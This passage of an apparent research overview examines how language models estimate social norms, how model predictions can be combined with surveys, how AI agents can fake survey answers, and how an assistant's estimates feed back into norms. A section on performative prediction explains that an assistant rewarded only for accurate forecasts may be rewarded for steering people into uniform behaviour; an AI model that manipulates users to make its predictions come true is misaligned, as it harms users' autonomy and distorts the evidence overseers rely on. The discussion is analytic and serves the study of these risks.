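Saha and colleagues scored each prediction by its Wasserstein distance from the survey, which they also used to measure changes in opinion. Suppose a survey finds that 50 per cent of people consider an undisclosed letter wrong, 30 per cent are unsure and 20 per cent see no problem, while a model predicts 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The running totals differ by 10 points after the first answer and 10 after the second, so the distance is (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10. They count a prediction as accurate if its distance is at most 0.10.

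For each model, the main test excluded the quarter of question-country pairs on which its undated predictions were furthest from every survey. Failures on the remaining pairs are therefore less likely to come from a lack of information about the country. The table gives the range across the six models. The last column shows the results if each model had given its undated prediction for both years.

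| Real change between the surveys | Dated predictions accurate for both years | Undated prediction accurate for both years |
|---|---|---|
| Stable (up to 0.03) | 54–80% | 64–88% |
| Moderate (0.03–0.10) | 44–66% | 48–68% |
| Strong (0.10–0.20) | 23–37% | 16–25% |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 10–20% | 0% |

Naming the years made the predictions worse where opinion had hardly changed, partly because the models predicted changes that hadn't happened. In 30 to 36 per cent of the stable pairs, a model's two predictions differed by more than 0.03, the limit Saha and colleagues set for stable opinion. Naming the years helped where opinion had changed a lot, since a single prediction could hardly be close to both surveys. Even then, most pairs had at least one inaccurate prediction.

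Models predicted the direction of a large change better than its size. After a very strong shift, they gave identical predictions for both years in 10 to 33 per cent of the pairs. When the predictions differed, they usually moved in the right direction but typically covered only 26 to 40 per cent of the real change. Llama's predictions about the importance of religion moved too little in the United States, not at all in Australia, the wrong way in India and too far in South Korea.

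The models' accuracy differed by region when opinion had shifted strongly. On the pairs from the World Values Survey where opinion was stable, accuracy was 71 to 73 per cent for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. After strong or very strong shifts, the models were accurate for both years in 35 per cent of Western pairs but only 16 per cent of those from the Middle East and North Africa. Testing the models only on stable questions would have missed this gap.

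### Twenty years of everyday norms

The supplement to the study of 90 societies contains the most direct test among these studies of whether models can track a norm rather than an attitude. Eriksson and colleagues used the 26 societies and 120 scenarios that appear in both the Global Study and the survey from 2000 to 2003. They asked each model for the average rating today and twenty years ago, then compared the difference with the measured change.

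| Model | Right direction | Right direction, without headphones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 62% |
| Always guessing "more permissive" | 56% | 51% |

Three of the four models did worse than a rule that always predicts greater permissiveness. GPT-5's and Claude's estimates correlated weakly with the measured changes, but the correlation disappeared when the researchers left out the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones. The spread of headphones is an unusually obvious change that people have written a great deal about. Without those scenarios, only Gemini's estimates still correlated clearly with the measured changes, at about 0.35, and Gemini greatly underestimated the size of the changes.

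Some of the measured change may come from differences between the samples. Many of the changes were also small, which makes their direction hard for anyone to predict. An assistant still should not tell a user with confidence how manners have changed since 2003.

### What could cause the lag and the compression

A missing date in the prompt isn't the main cause of the models' errors. Adding the year of the latest survey changed the models' average distance from that survey on the map by less than 0.01, and in ChronoCulture naming the newer year helped little or not at all on average. The training cutoff is also an unlikely cause, since models released in 2026 almost certainly had training data from after the latest World Values Survey results. The models don't simply avoid the ends of a scale either. Within a society, their ratings of different scenarios were 33 to 58 per cent more spread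 out than people's.

Other explanations are plausible but untested. Old text may outweigh recent text in the training data. A lack of text from some countries may also contribute, although Daryani and colleagues point out that most of the East and South-East Asian countries with the largest errors have plenty of text online. A model may also contain the information even if a simple prompt doesn't bring it out, and the improvement with local-language prompts gives this some support. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on text from different periods and gave them the same questions, which a developer could do to separate these causes.

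### What the tests leave out

The models in these tests all produced numbers, but users mostly ask for advice. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well models' ordinary advice agrees with people's. They used 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel of guests advises listeners. One language model extracted the suggestions from the panel's discussion and from each tested model's answer, and another matched them. Advice from a small model by the French company Mistral matched the panel's most closely, ahead of GPT-5 and four others. Agreement was higher on conflicts with neighbours and on shared living.

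This ranking needs some caution because one of the two measures lowers a model's score for suggestions the panel didn't make, even if Danes would find them acceptable. It divides the number of matching suggestions by the total number of suggestions from the panel and the model. If the panel and a model each make 8 suggestions and 4 match, the score is 4 / 16 = 0.25. Another model that makes the same 4 matching suggestions among 16 scores 4 / 24 = 0.17. Kostiuk and colleagues also acknowledge that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air, so the panel's advice is not a full record of Danish norms.

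None of these five studies tested models on estimating both what people privately think and what they believe others think. It is therefore unknown whether a model could detect pluralistic ignorance or would only repeat the norm people profess in public. The studies also didn't cover who would enforce a norm. For the condolence letter, the user couldn't learn from a model's estimate of the average rating whether the bereaved colleague, a manager or nobody would complain.

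Newer models aren't reliably better at estimating norms. GPT-5.4 had larger errors and more compression than GPT-5 on the 90 societies, though GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4, with the settings used, did not. On ChronoCulture, GPT-5.4 was accurate for both years on 80 per cent of stable pairs and 20 per cent of very strong shifts, compared with 67 and 14 per cent for the much older GPT-4o. But for the very strong shifts where its predictions changed, the predicted change was typically 26 per cent of the real one, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o. Eriksson and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 on the norms, so a developer who wants to use a model of that generation to estimate norms should run the same comparisons first, including the ones with two dates.

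## Combining new survey answers with model predictions

A developer can combine a language model's inexpensive estimates with a smaller number of survey answers. The benefit depends on whether the errors in the estimates and the survey answers have the same causes.

### People and models make different mistakes

*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* reports the comparison that Strimling and colleagues had called for. Six models and 320 people estimated American norms across the 555 everyday scenarios. The models were clearly more accurate than the average person. People often treated a behaviour as simply right or wrong, even though they had been asked to estimate an average. But they made different mistakes, so averaging their estimates greatly improved accuracy. Different models made similar mistakes, as did repeated runs of the same model, so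 averaging the models' estimates hardly helped. Mixtures of human and model estimates were substantially better than either kind alone.

The reason is that each estimate's error has a part that the whole group shares and a part peculiar to that estimate. The average of k estimates has a typical error of

√(shared² + individual² / k).

Averaging reduces only the second part. The figures below are invented and use the scale from 0 to 9.

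| | Shared error | Individual error | One estimate | Average of 6 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.53 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Models | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

One person's answer is twice as far off as one model's prediction here, but a hundred people's answers combined are closer than the combined predictions of any number of models. Adding the models' predictions to the people's answers can still help if the two groups' shared errors have different causes and partly cancel.

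Earlier experiments had similar results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2026), mixed groups of 2 to 16 members did better than groups of only people or only models. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024), neuroscience experts and three language models tried to tell real study abstracts from altered ones. Adding a person to any team of models improved its accuracy, even though the models were individually slightly better than the experts. Yáñez and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink as models improve.

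A crowd's estimate is also wrong when its members share a mistaken belief. If more of the Saudi men had guessed how many others supported women working, the result would only have been a more precise underestimate.

### How much weight to give the model

If a model's error and a survey's error are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by the other's squared error. With M for the model's typical error and S for the survey's standard error,

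weight on the survey = M² / (M² + S²)

combined error = √(M² × S² / (M² + S²)).

With a model error of 0.8 and a survey standard error of 0.4, the survey gets 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 80 per cent of the weight. The combined error is √(0.64 × 0.16 / 0.80), or about 0.36. If the model estimates a rating of 3.0 and the survey gives 4.0, the combined estimate is 3.8. The tracking model described earlier uses the same rule to weigh an old survey against a new one.

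A model error of 0.8 is slightly optimistic for the six-point scale of the Global Study of Everyday Norms. Eriksson and colleagues report average errors of 0.68 to 0.93 points, but the formula uses the root mean square error, which is usually larger. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, a standard error of 0.4 corresponds to about 12 raters, and the model's prediction adds as much information as (1.4 / 0.8)² ≈ 3 more. This is useful with 12 raters, but with the 54 that the study had for each scenario, adding the prediction would reduce the error only from 0.191 to 0.185.

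Bang, Kim and colleagues used the same idea to rate sixteen models in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026). They count a model as worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as the answers of r random people. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth 6 to 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, they were worth 7 to 49. For a yes-or-no question that divides people 60 to 40, a sample of 23 respondents has a typical error of 10 percentage points, and a sample of 49 has a typical error of 7.

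Using several models added little. On the older surveys, the sixteen models together were worth 25 respondents, two more than the best model alone. They would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated, but when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

The weight can be approximate, since Bang and colleagues show that giving a model any weight up to twice the right one is better on average than ignoring the model. However, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and an average weight is far too high for those. If the model and the survey differ by far more than their typical errors explain, the developer should check the survey and then rely on it alone.

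### Correcting many predictions with a few answers

Weighting treats the model's error as random, but a model that is always too strict has a bias that a developer can measure and remove. Prediction-powered inference does this. The developer needs a large file describing members of the group, such as census records, and a small random sample of people who answer the question. A model predicts everyone's answer, and the estimate is

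average prediction in the large file + average of (answer − prediction) in the sample.

Suppose a model predicts how 10,000 office workers would rate an undisclosed condolence letter, and its predictions average 3.0. Two hundred randomly chosen workers then give an average rating of 4.1, but the model predicted an average of 3.2 for them. The correction is the difference, +0.9, and adding it to 3.0 gives an estimate of 3.9. This is lower than the sample's average because the sample happened to include people with higher predicted ratings than the workers as a whole.

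The model's strictness doesn't bias the estimate, because the correction removes any error that is the same for everyone. The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts differences between people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and the gaps between answers and predictions have a standard deviation of 1.8, the standard error falls from 2 / √200 = 0.141 to 1.8 / √200 = 0.127. The 200 answers are then about as informative as 247 would be without the model, ignoring the small sampling error of the large file.

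Real gains are smaller. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. Statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by 7 to 12 per cent on average. The best language models increased it by less than 3 per cent, equivalent to about 100 extra people in an opinion survey of 3,544. The language models were older or smaller, such as GPT-5-mini, and their predictions were based only on facts like age, education and income, which have little bearing on many opinions.

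Language models have an advantage when a question has no past answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents. A developer could therefore use a language model for the first survey on a new norm and train a statistical model once answers accumulate.

The method fails if the sample and the large file represent different groups. If people who dislike AI refuse to take part, the correction will be wrong however good the predictions are. The same happens if the two sources record facts such as occupation differently. It is also a mistake to train the model on the answers used for the correction, because the gaps between its predictions and those answers will then look smaller than they would for new people.

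Poor predictions can also make the estimate less precise. If they have a standard deviation of 1 but are uncorrelated with the answers, the variance of the gaps is 4 + 1 = 5 instead of 4, and 200 respondents give only as much precision as 160 would without the predictions. With very small samples, the correction is unstable. Because the correction is an average, it can also miss differences between groups. A model's predictions could be accurate for younger workers and far too strict for older ones, so a developer who wants estimates for each group needs enough answers from each.

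### Using one real answer to improve another estimate

A model tends to make similar errors on related questions, which allows one survey result to correct several predictions. In the hypothetical country described earlier, 60 per cent of all adults and 30 per cent of younger ones favour disclosing AI help. If a model predicts 45 and 20 per cent, and a survey has established the national figure, the developer can keep the model's gap and add it to the survey result:

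60 + (20 − 45) = 35 per cent.

The error for younger adults falls from 10 points to 5 because most of it affected both predictions.

Bang and colleagues tested this on 246 questions from weekly American polls, with results for twenty groups. Without any help, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, estimated a group's answers as accurately as a survey of 27 of its members. The calculation above raised this number to 116, and giving the model the overall result in the prompt raised it to 163. Using the overall result alone as the estimate for every group was only as accurate as surveying 15 members.

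When Claude Fable 5.2 was also shown half of a poll's results, its predictions for the other half became as useful as answers from about 50 respondents, up from 31. Recent results from other pollsters barely helped. These were national polls taken around an election, and the groups were large, such as women or members of a party. The staff of one firm could differ from the country in ways no model has information about.

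### Simulated respondents

Some researchers and companies give a model a profile, such as that of a 45-year-old nurse, and ask it to answer questions as that person might. A digital twin is a simulation based on a real person's earlier answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a dataset for building twins of over 2,000 people. These twins reached an average accuracy of 72 per cent on questions held back for testing.

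Accuracy for individuals doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the group. If 70 per cent of people accept undisclosed letters and 30 per cent object, twins who all accept them predict 70 per cent of individuals correctly but put acceptance at 100 per cent. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. They were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults, according to the overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026). An assistant using these respondents could describe a disputed norm as settled.

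Simulated respondents also do worst where an assistant most needs new information. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested twins that came within about 2 points of real polls on two much-polled political questions, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent ones. Their report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. But Bang and colleagues' figures imply typical errors of a similar size. Their simulated panels of sixteen people also did not consistently do better than a model asked for the percentages directly.

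Simulating more people doesn't reduce the model error they all share. A sample of 5,000 simulated people would appear to have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, but the shared error could still be 10 points.

### Missing years and the next questions

If a developer wants an estimate for a year without a survey, the last survey result is hard to improve on when the gap is short. For 44 questions that a pollster repeated within five weeks, Bang and colleagues found that the earlier result was as accurate as a survey of 286 respondents. Pooling it with a model's prediction raised that equivalent sample size by at most 1 per cent. With the earlier result in its prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 reached the equivalent of 390 respondents, but no other model clearly improved on the earlier result.

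Opinion seldom moves much in five weeks, so this is weak evidence about gaps of several years. The tests of timing described earlier suggest that models have little to add over such gaps. If surveys found 40 per cent support in 2022 and 60 per cent in 2026, a straight line gives 50 per cent for 2024. If the norm moves in random yearly steps of 6.6 points, as the surveys of British students suggested for AI-generated text, the typical error of that 2024 figure would be 6.6 points even if both surveys were perfect. Before trusting a model to do better, researchers should hide a survey they already have from the model and check whether its estimate for that year is more accurate than the straight line's.

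Models are more useful for deciding what to ask next. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues registered predictions for the 22 new questions in the 2026 Baltimore Area Survey before anyone had answered them (*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, 2026). They had GPT-4.1 answer as each of the 1,271 people in the previous year's survey. The simulated answers ranked the questions fairly well by average answer (correlation 0.71) and very well by the difference between city and county residents (0.88).

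The model's predictions were much worse at identifying the questions on which people disagreed most (a correlation of 0.31), although disagreement is a good reason to survey a norm. Training the model on an earlier survey raised the correlation to 0.44. The predictions were close to useless for ranking questions by the difference between conservatives and liberals (0.08), but those differences were so small that even two random halves of the human sample agreed only weakly on the ranking (0.35).

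It is better to ask fewer people every question than to ask more people only half of them. In Bang and colleagues' comparison, asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with Claude Fable 5.2's predictions was worth 81 respondents per question, while asking 100 people half the questions and predicting the rest was worth 72. If the developer has to cut questions, the survey should keep at least one from each family of similar questions. When the prompt included the result for one member of a family, such as the popularity of one of several politicians, the strongest models' predictions for the others were worth more than five times as many respondents. A developer might therefore ask about disclosure in condolence letters, let the model predict the answers for thank-you notes, and leave questions with a recent result for a later round.

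### When AI answers the survey

All these methods assume that the survey answers come from people. Many online surveys are opt-in, so anyone can sign up and earn a small reward for each survey they complete. Pew Research Center calculates that somebody with five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 each, could make $30,000 a month. Paying people to guess others' answers, as economists do, increases the incentive to have AI answer for them.

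Fake answers are especially harmful when a developer uses the survey to correct a model. Say the true average rating is 3.9, the model's estimate is 3.0, and a fifth of the answers come from programs that repeat that estimate. The survey average falls to 0.8 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 3.72, and the correction shrinks from 0.9 to 0.72. The model then looks more accurate than it is, so the developer gives it more weight in the next estimate.

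The extent of the problem is uncertain. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) examined an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024. About 1 per cent of the written answers probably came from AI, but these had a distinctive style, and others may have gone unnoticed. AI agents have also improved greatly since then. Human carelessness and fraud were a larger problem in that survey, with 18 per cent of respondents claiming at least one thing that was almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station.

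Mercer compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. One measure of their presence was the share of respondents who answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions.

| Check | Respondents removed | "Yes" to ten or more, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions about near-impossible claims | 18% | 1% |
| Commercial screening before the survey | 48% | 2% |
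| Matching names and addresses to voter records | 64% | 12% |

Matching made the sample worse because many honest people declined to give their details, while some bogus respondents supplied details that matched. The screening service removed nearly half the sample, so it may have excluded many honest people too. We can infer little from these results about protection against AI, since a capable model would deny having been in space.

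Recruiting panel members at random and offline, as Pew Research Center does, is a stronger defence. Each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average, for about $11 each, so cheating with AI would earn only around $22 a month. Members could still ask an AI assistant what to answer. A developer could check for this by interviewing a small random part of the sample in person and comparing their answers with the rest, although some differences could arise because people answer differently when somebody is watching.

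### Learning from the assistant's own conversations

People ask a widely used assistant about manners every day, and many of their questions are about situations that no survey has covered. If far more users begin asking whether to mention AI in a condolence letter, the developer can find out within days, at almost no extra cost.

But users aren't a random sample, and the ones who ask about a norm are probably less sure of it than those who don't. On some subjects, few people ask. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), Van Green reports that 8 per cent of American adults were using chatbots for that purpose. Collecting more conversations doesn't remove the bias. If conversations overstate support for disclosure by 10 percentage points, a million of them are about as accurate as a random sample of 25 people.

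What users write is also ambiguous evidence. Someone who asks for a letter without a note may think that notes are tactless, or may never have thought about it. A user who reports that a colleague was offended gives better evidence about the norm, but people are more likely to mention an offence than a letter that caused no trouble. Some users will also repeat what an assistant told them, which a later section discusses.

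Privacy is another objection. A conversation about a condolence letter may reveal a death, an illness or a family quarrel, and the bereaved colleague never agreed to let researchers use it. Removing names isn't enough when the workplace and circumstances identify the people. Asking users for separate permission respects their choice, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and users can't consent for the colleague.

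On balance, conversations with an AI assistant are better for noticing that a norm may be changing than for measuring the change. With users' permission, a developer could count how often a subject comes up, delete the text and withhold small counts. A sharp rise would be a reason to survey a random sample of people, including those who don't use the assistant.

### What a usable estimate should state

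Whichever methods a developer uses, the assistant needs more than a single number. The invented record below contains what it would need for the condolence letter.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Group | Office workers in one country |
| Situation | Sending a close colleague a condolence letter without saying that an AI drafted it |
| Date | 3–14 November 2026 |
| Private opinion | 30% object (±4.5 points) |
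| Empirical expectation | On average, people guess that 55% of senders don't mention the AI (±2.5 points) |
| Normative expectation | On average, people guess that 60% object (±2.5 points) |
| Spread of ratings | Very inappropriate 15%, somewhat inappropriate 15%, somewhat appropriate 30%, very appropriate 40% |
| Spread of guesses about objections | Half lie between 43% and 77% |
| Evidence | 400 randomly chosen respondents, no model predictions |

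If model predictions contributed, the last row should give their weight, and the margins of error should include the model's typical error on similar questions. The record should also give the response rate, because a margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled, and people who didn't respond might have answered differently. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives a margin of 1.6 points for its 5,119 respondents, who were 87 per cent of the panel members it contacted. The response rate was 3 per cent after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it.

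A user needs only the private and perceived figures, the date, and a warning that the figures are national and the user's own office may be different.

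## How an assistant's estimate can change the norm

Suppose a user guesses that 60 per cent of office workers object to condolence letters written with undisclosed AI help, and an assistant says the figure is 30. The user may then decide not to disclose that AI helped write a letter. If the assistant gives millions of people the same answer, it may change the norm and therefore what the next survey finds. This effect of an assistant's answers on the norm it later measures is called feedback.

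### Three routes from an estimate to a norm

An assistant can change a norm most directly by telling people what others do or think. A figure for how many senders mention the AI changes empirical expectations, and a figure for how many people object changes normative ones. A figure for behaviour can change normative expectations too, so an assistant that reports only how many people send letters without mentioning the AI could make the practice look more acceptable than it is. The reverse is less likely, because people who learn that others approve of a behaviour may not conclude that it is common, as Bicchieri and Dimant explain in *Nudging with Care* (2019). The effect also depends on which group the figure describes. In research on sanitation in India, Bicchieri and colleagues found that neighbours were not a reference group for people's decisions, so news about neighbours would have had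 little effect. Office workers may be just as indifferent to a national figure.

An assistant can also change a norm by drafting and advising in line with its estimate, even if it never mentions the estimate. This changes behaviour first, and then the empirical expectations of everyone who sees the behaviour, including people who don't use the assistant. The effect is stronger when the assistant adds something than when it leaves something out. Readers will notice that notes have become common if the assistant adds one to every condolence letter, but they will see nothing unusual if it leaves the notes out.

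Tone can change in the same way. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), emails written by people had an average tact score of 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the range GPT-4o preferred. Emails written entirely by models tended to score above that range, while people's emails rewritten by a model fell within it. If enough people have their emails rewritten, recipients may come to expect that much tact from everyone. Stronger models also tended to prefer more tactful emails than weaker ones, so recipients' expectations could shift when a developer releases a new model.

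The slowest route is supplying text that later models learn from. This affects people's expectations indirectly, by changing the next model's estimate, which then reaches people through reports, drafts and advice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them and then learn the reinforced beliefs.

### Can a published forecast still come true?

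Economists worried about feedback long before AI assistants existed. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for this reaction. Under certain conditions, at least one forecast will still come true after everyone has heard it.

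Suppose a forecaster publishes a figure P for the share of senders who will mention AI help in a condolence letter, and the share who then do so is

R(P) = 20 + 0.5 × P.

Suppose the percentage of people who add a note is 20 plus half the percentage they think add one. Without a forecast, people guess 20 per cent, and 30 per cent add a note. If the forecaster publishes 30 and people believe it, the figure rises to 35. If the forecaster publishes 40, the result is 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40, which matches the forecast.

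Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the general proof with a square graph that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100 per cent. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks every point where the forecast equals the outcome. A curve shows the outcome that follows from people's reactions to each forecast. It starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal, because an outcome can't be below 0, and ends at the right edge on or below the diagonal, because an outcome can't exceed 100. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

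The proof assumes that outcomes have an upper and a lower limit and that reactions don't jump suddenly. An office of 20 people doesn't quite meet the second condition, since one person changes the result by five percentage points. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Even when such a forecast exists, finding it can be hard. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast.

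Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published. Suppose 10 per cent of senders add a note when the forecast is 30 per cent or less, and 90 per cent do when it is 70 per cent or more. Between those forecasts, the share rises two points for each point of the forecast. A forecast of 10, 50 or 90 per cent would then come true. The forecast of 50 is unstable, because publishing 51 produces 52, and publishing 52 produces 54. Someone who checked only whether the forecast matched the outcome could not tell that the same society might have settled on a very different norm.

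When people want to do what others do, more than one forecast can be self-confirming. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and calls those who want to do the opposite "hermits", such as drivers who avoid the road they expect others to take. In Palacio-Vera's model, a range of forecasts can come true if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster. Elections may involve both types. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, describes some voters who move towards the leading party and others who move towards a trailing one. Under Bicchieri's definition, people who follow a social norm are mostly trackers, so an assistant they trust could help determine which norm they end up following.

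### Why accuracy can reward influence

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes, even if a small change in the forecast can sharply change how people react. But these forecasts can be nearly useless. In one example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast can be correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and a figure just above it is right on average, but predicts each event no better than a coin toss.

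If the event is that a sender adds a note, the average squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25. A forecast of 0 per cent would lead 1 per cent of senders to add a note, with an average squared error of only 0.01. A forecast of 100 per cent would do equally well, so the forecaster gets the best score by making nearly everybody behave alike.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting the data as they are) from steering (changing the data to make them easier to predict). Both reduce prediction errors, so a developer who rewards an assistant only for accurate predictions after release may reward it for steering people, even if nobody intended that.

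### Retraining on data that the model has changed

When a model's predictions go wrong, developers commonly retrain it on newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) examined what happens if the model itself has changed those data. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

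A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. Retraining such a model gives the same model again. To reach a stable point, a developer can release a model, collect new data, fit the best model to them, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, the error that training minimises. γ is its least curvature around its lowest point, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the data or parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, a distance of 8 shrinks to at most 4, then 2, then 1.

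For a single estimate with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that changing the estimate by one point changes the outcome by less than one point. The proof doesn't directly cover language models, because their loss doesn't have the required bowl shape. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A group of hermits could react this way to an assistant's reports.

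Retraining can also converge to a poor model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which retraining converges to the only stable point, even though every other model would make smaller errors on the data its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never contradict the model.

Qiu and colleagues model a related danger, in which people and an assistant learn from each other without realising how much their evidence overlaps. Each user has some evidence about an unknown quantity and also listens to the assistant, which combines all the users' beliefs. Users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it contains their own views, and so count those views twice. If a is the weight the assistant gives each user and b is the weight each user gives the assistant, the group becomes confident of a false answer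 when

number of users × a × b > 1.

With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. For an assistant with millions of users, the threshold is less alarming than it looks, because the assistant may give each user only a tiny weight. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking and information from sources other than users could prevent this outcome. But a norm has no correct value independent of people's beliefs, so fact-checkers would have to find out what people would have believed without the assistant.

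### A small model of feedback

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let n be the share of office workers who think a sender should mention AI help, u the share who would think so if the assistant didn't exist, and e the assistant's estimate. Suppose that

n = (1 − λ) × u + λ × e.

The number λ measures the assistant's influence. If 40 per cent of office workers consult it and those who do move halfway from their own view to its estimate, λ is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

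If u doesn't change, regular surveys correct a wrong first estimate. Say u is 60 and the assistant first estimates 80. The norm becomes 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64. If the developer measures this and updates the estimate to 64, the norm falls to 60.8, and after another update to about 60.2. Each round leaves a fifth of the previous error, as Perdomo and colleagues' condition implies with ε = λ = 0.2.

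Now suppose that u falls by one point a year and e repeats the norm of six years ago, which is about the average lag that Daryani and colleagues found for GPT-5.5. Once the norm has settled into a steady decline, it stays a fixed distance g behind u. The estimate is then g + 6 points behind u, and since it has a weight of λ,

g = λ × (g + 6), so g = 6λ / (1 − λ).

With λ at 0.2, g is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 points. For example, when u has fallen to 40, the assistant still reports 47.5, so the norm is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 47.5 = 41.5.

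A developer would normally check the estimate against a survey, which measures the norm, n. The survey gives 41.5, so the assistant's error seems to be 6 points. The six-year lag causes all of this error, which would be the same if nobody listened to the assistant. The check therefore can't show that the assistant has moved the norm 1.5 points from where it would otherwise have been.

| Influence (λ) | Assistant's error when checked against n | Norm's eventual distance behind u |
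|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.2 | 6 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 6 points | 6 points |
| 0.8 | 6 points | 24 points |
| 0.9 | 6 points | 54 points |

The larger distances would take decades to build up. With λ at 0.9, the norm would be about 15 points behind after 18 years. With λ at 0.99, u would fall by 12 points in the first 12 years, while the norm would fall by about 0.2. If λ were exactly 1, the assistant would repeat the old norm and people would adopt it again, whatever they would otherwise have thought.

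More recent estimates reduce the problem. If the assistant repeats last year's norm, the distance falls from 1.5 to 0.25 points with λ at 0.2. But with λ at 0.9, the distance is still 9 points, although the assistant now seems to be wrong by only 1 point.

Other errors can reinforce themselves in the same way. If u is constant and the assistant always overestimates the share by 5 points, the norm settles 5λ / (1 − λ) points above u, which is 1.25 points if λ is 0.2 and 45 if it is 0.9. An assistant that understates the differences between societies could make them more alike. If two countries would differ by 10 points without the assistant, and it always reports half of the current difference, the real difference shrinks to 8.9 points when λ is 0.2.

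The model leaves out a lot, including differences in how much people rely on an assistant. Some people may react against the assistant, which would make λ negative for them. The model also treats u as independent of the past, but people who have followed a norm for years may keep following it after they stop using the assistant. The size of λ is an empirical question, and the next section covers the evidence on how assistants affect users.

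### When everyone adopts a model's judgment

Feedback can also change how people treat each other. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) studied models that give their own judgments of people's conduct instead of estimating what others think of it. They gave 21 language models 43,200 short descriptions of someone who either helped or refused to help another person. They told the models whether the other person had a good or bad reputation, and asked them to judge the potential helper as good or bad.

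Nearly all the models rated it good to help a person with a good reputation and bad to refuse. Their ratings differed when the person had a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues then calculated how often people would help each other if everyone adopted a given rule. In their mathematical model, 100 people meet in pairs, a person who helps loses a fifth of what the receiver gains, and people tend to copy successful strategies. The table shows the results for four well-known rules when everyone agrees about each person's reputation.

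| Rule | Helping a person with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | How often people help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

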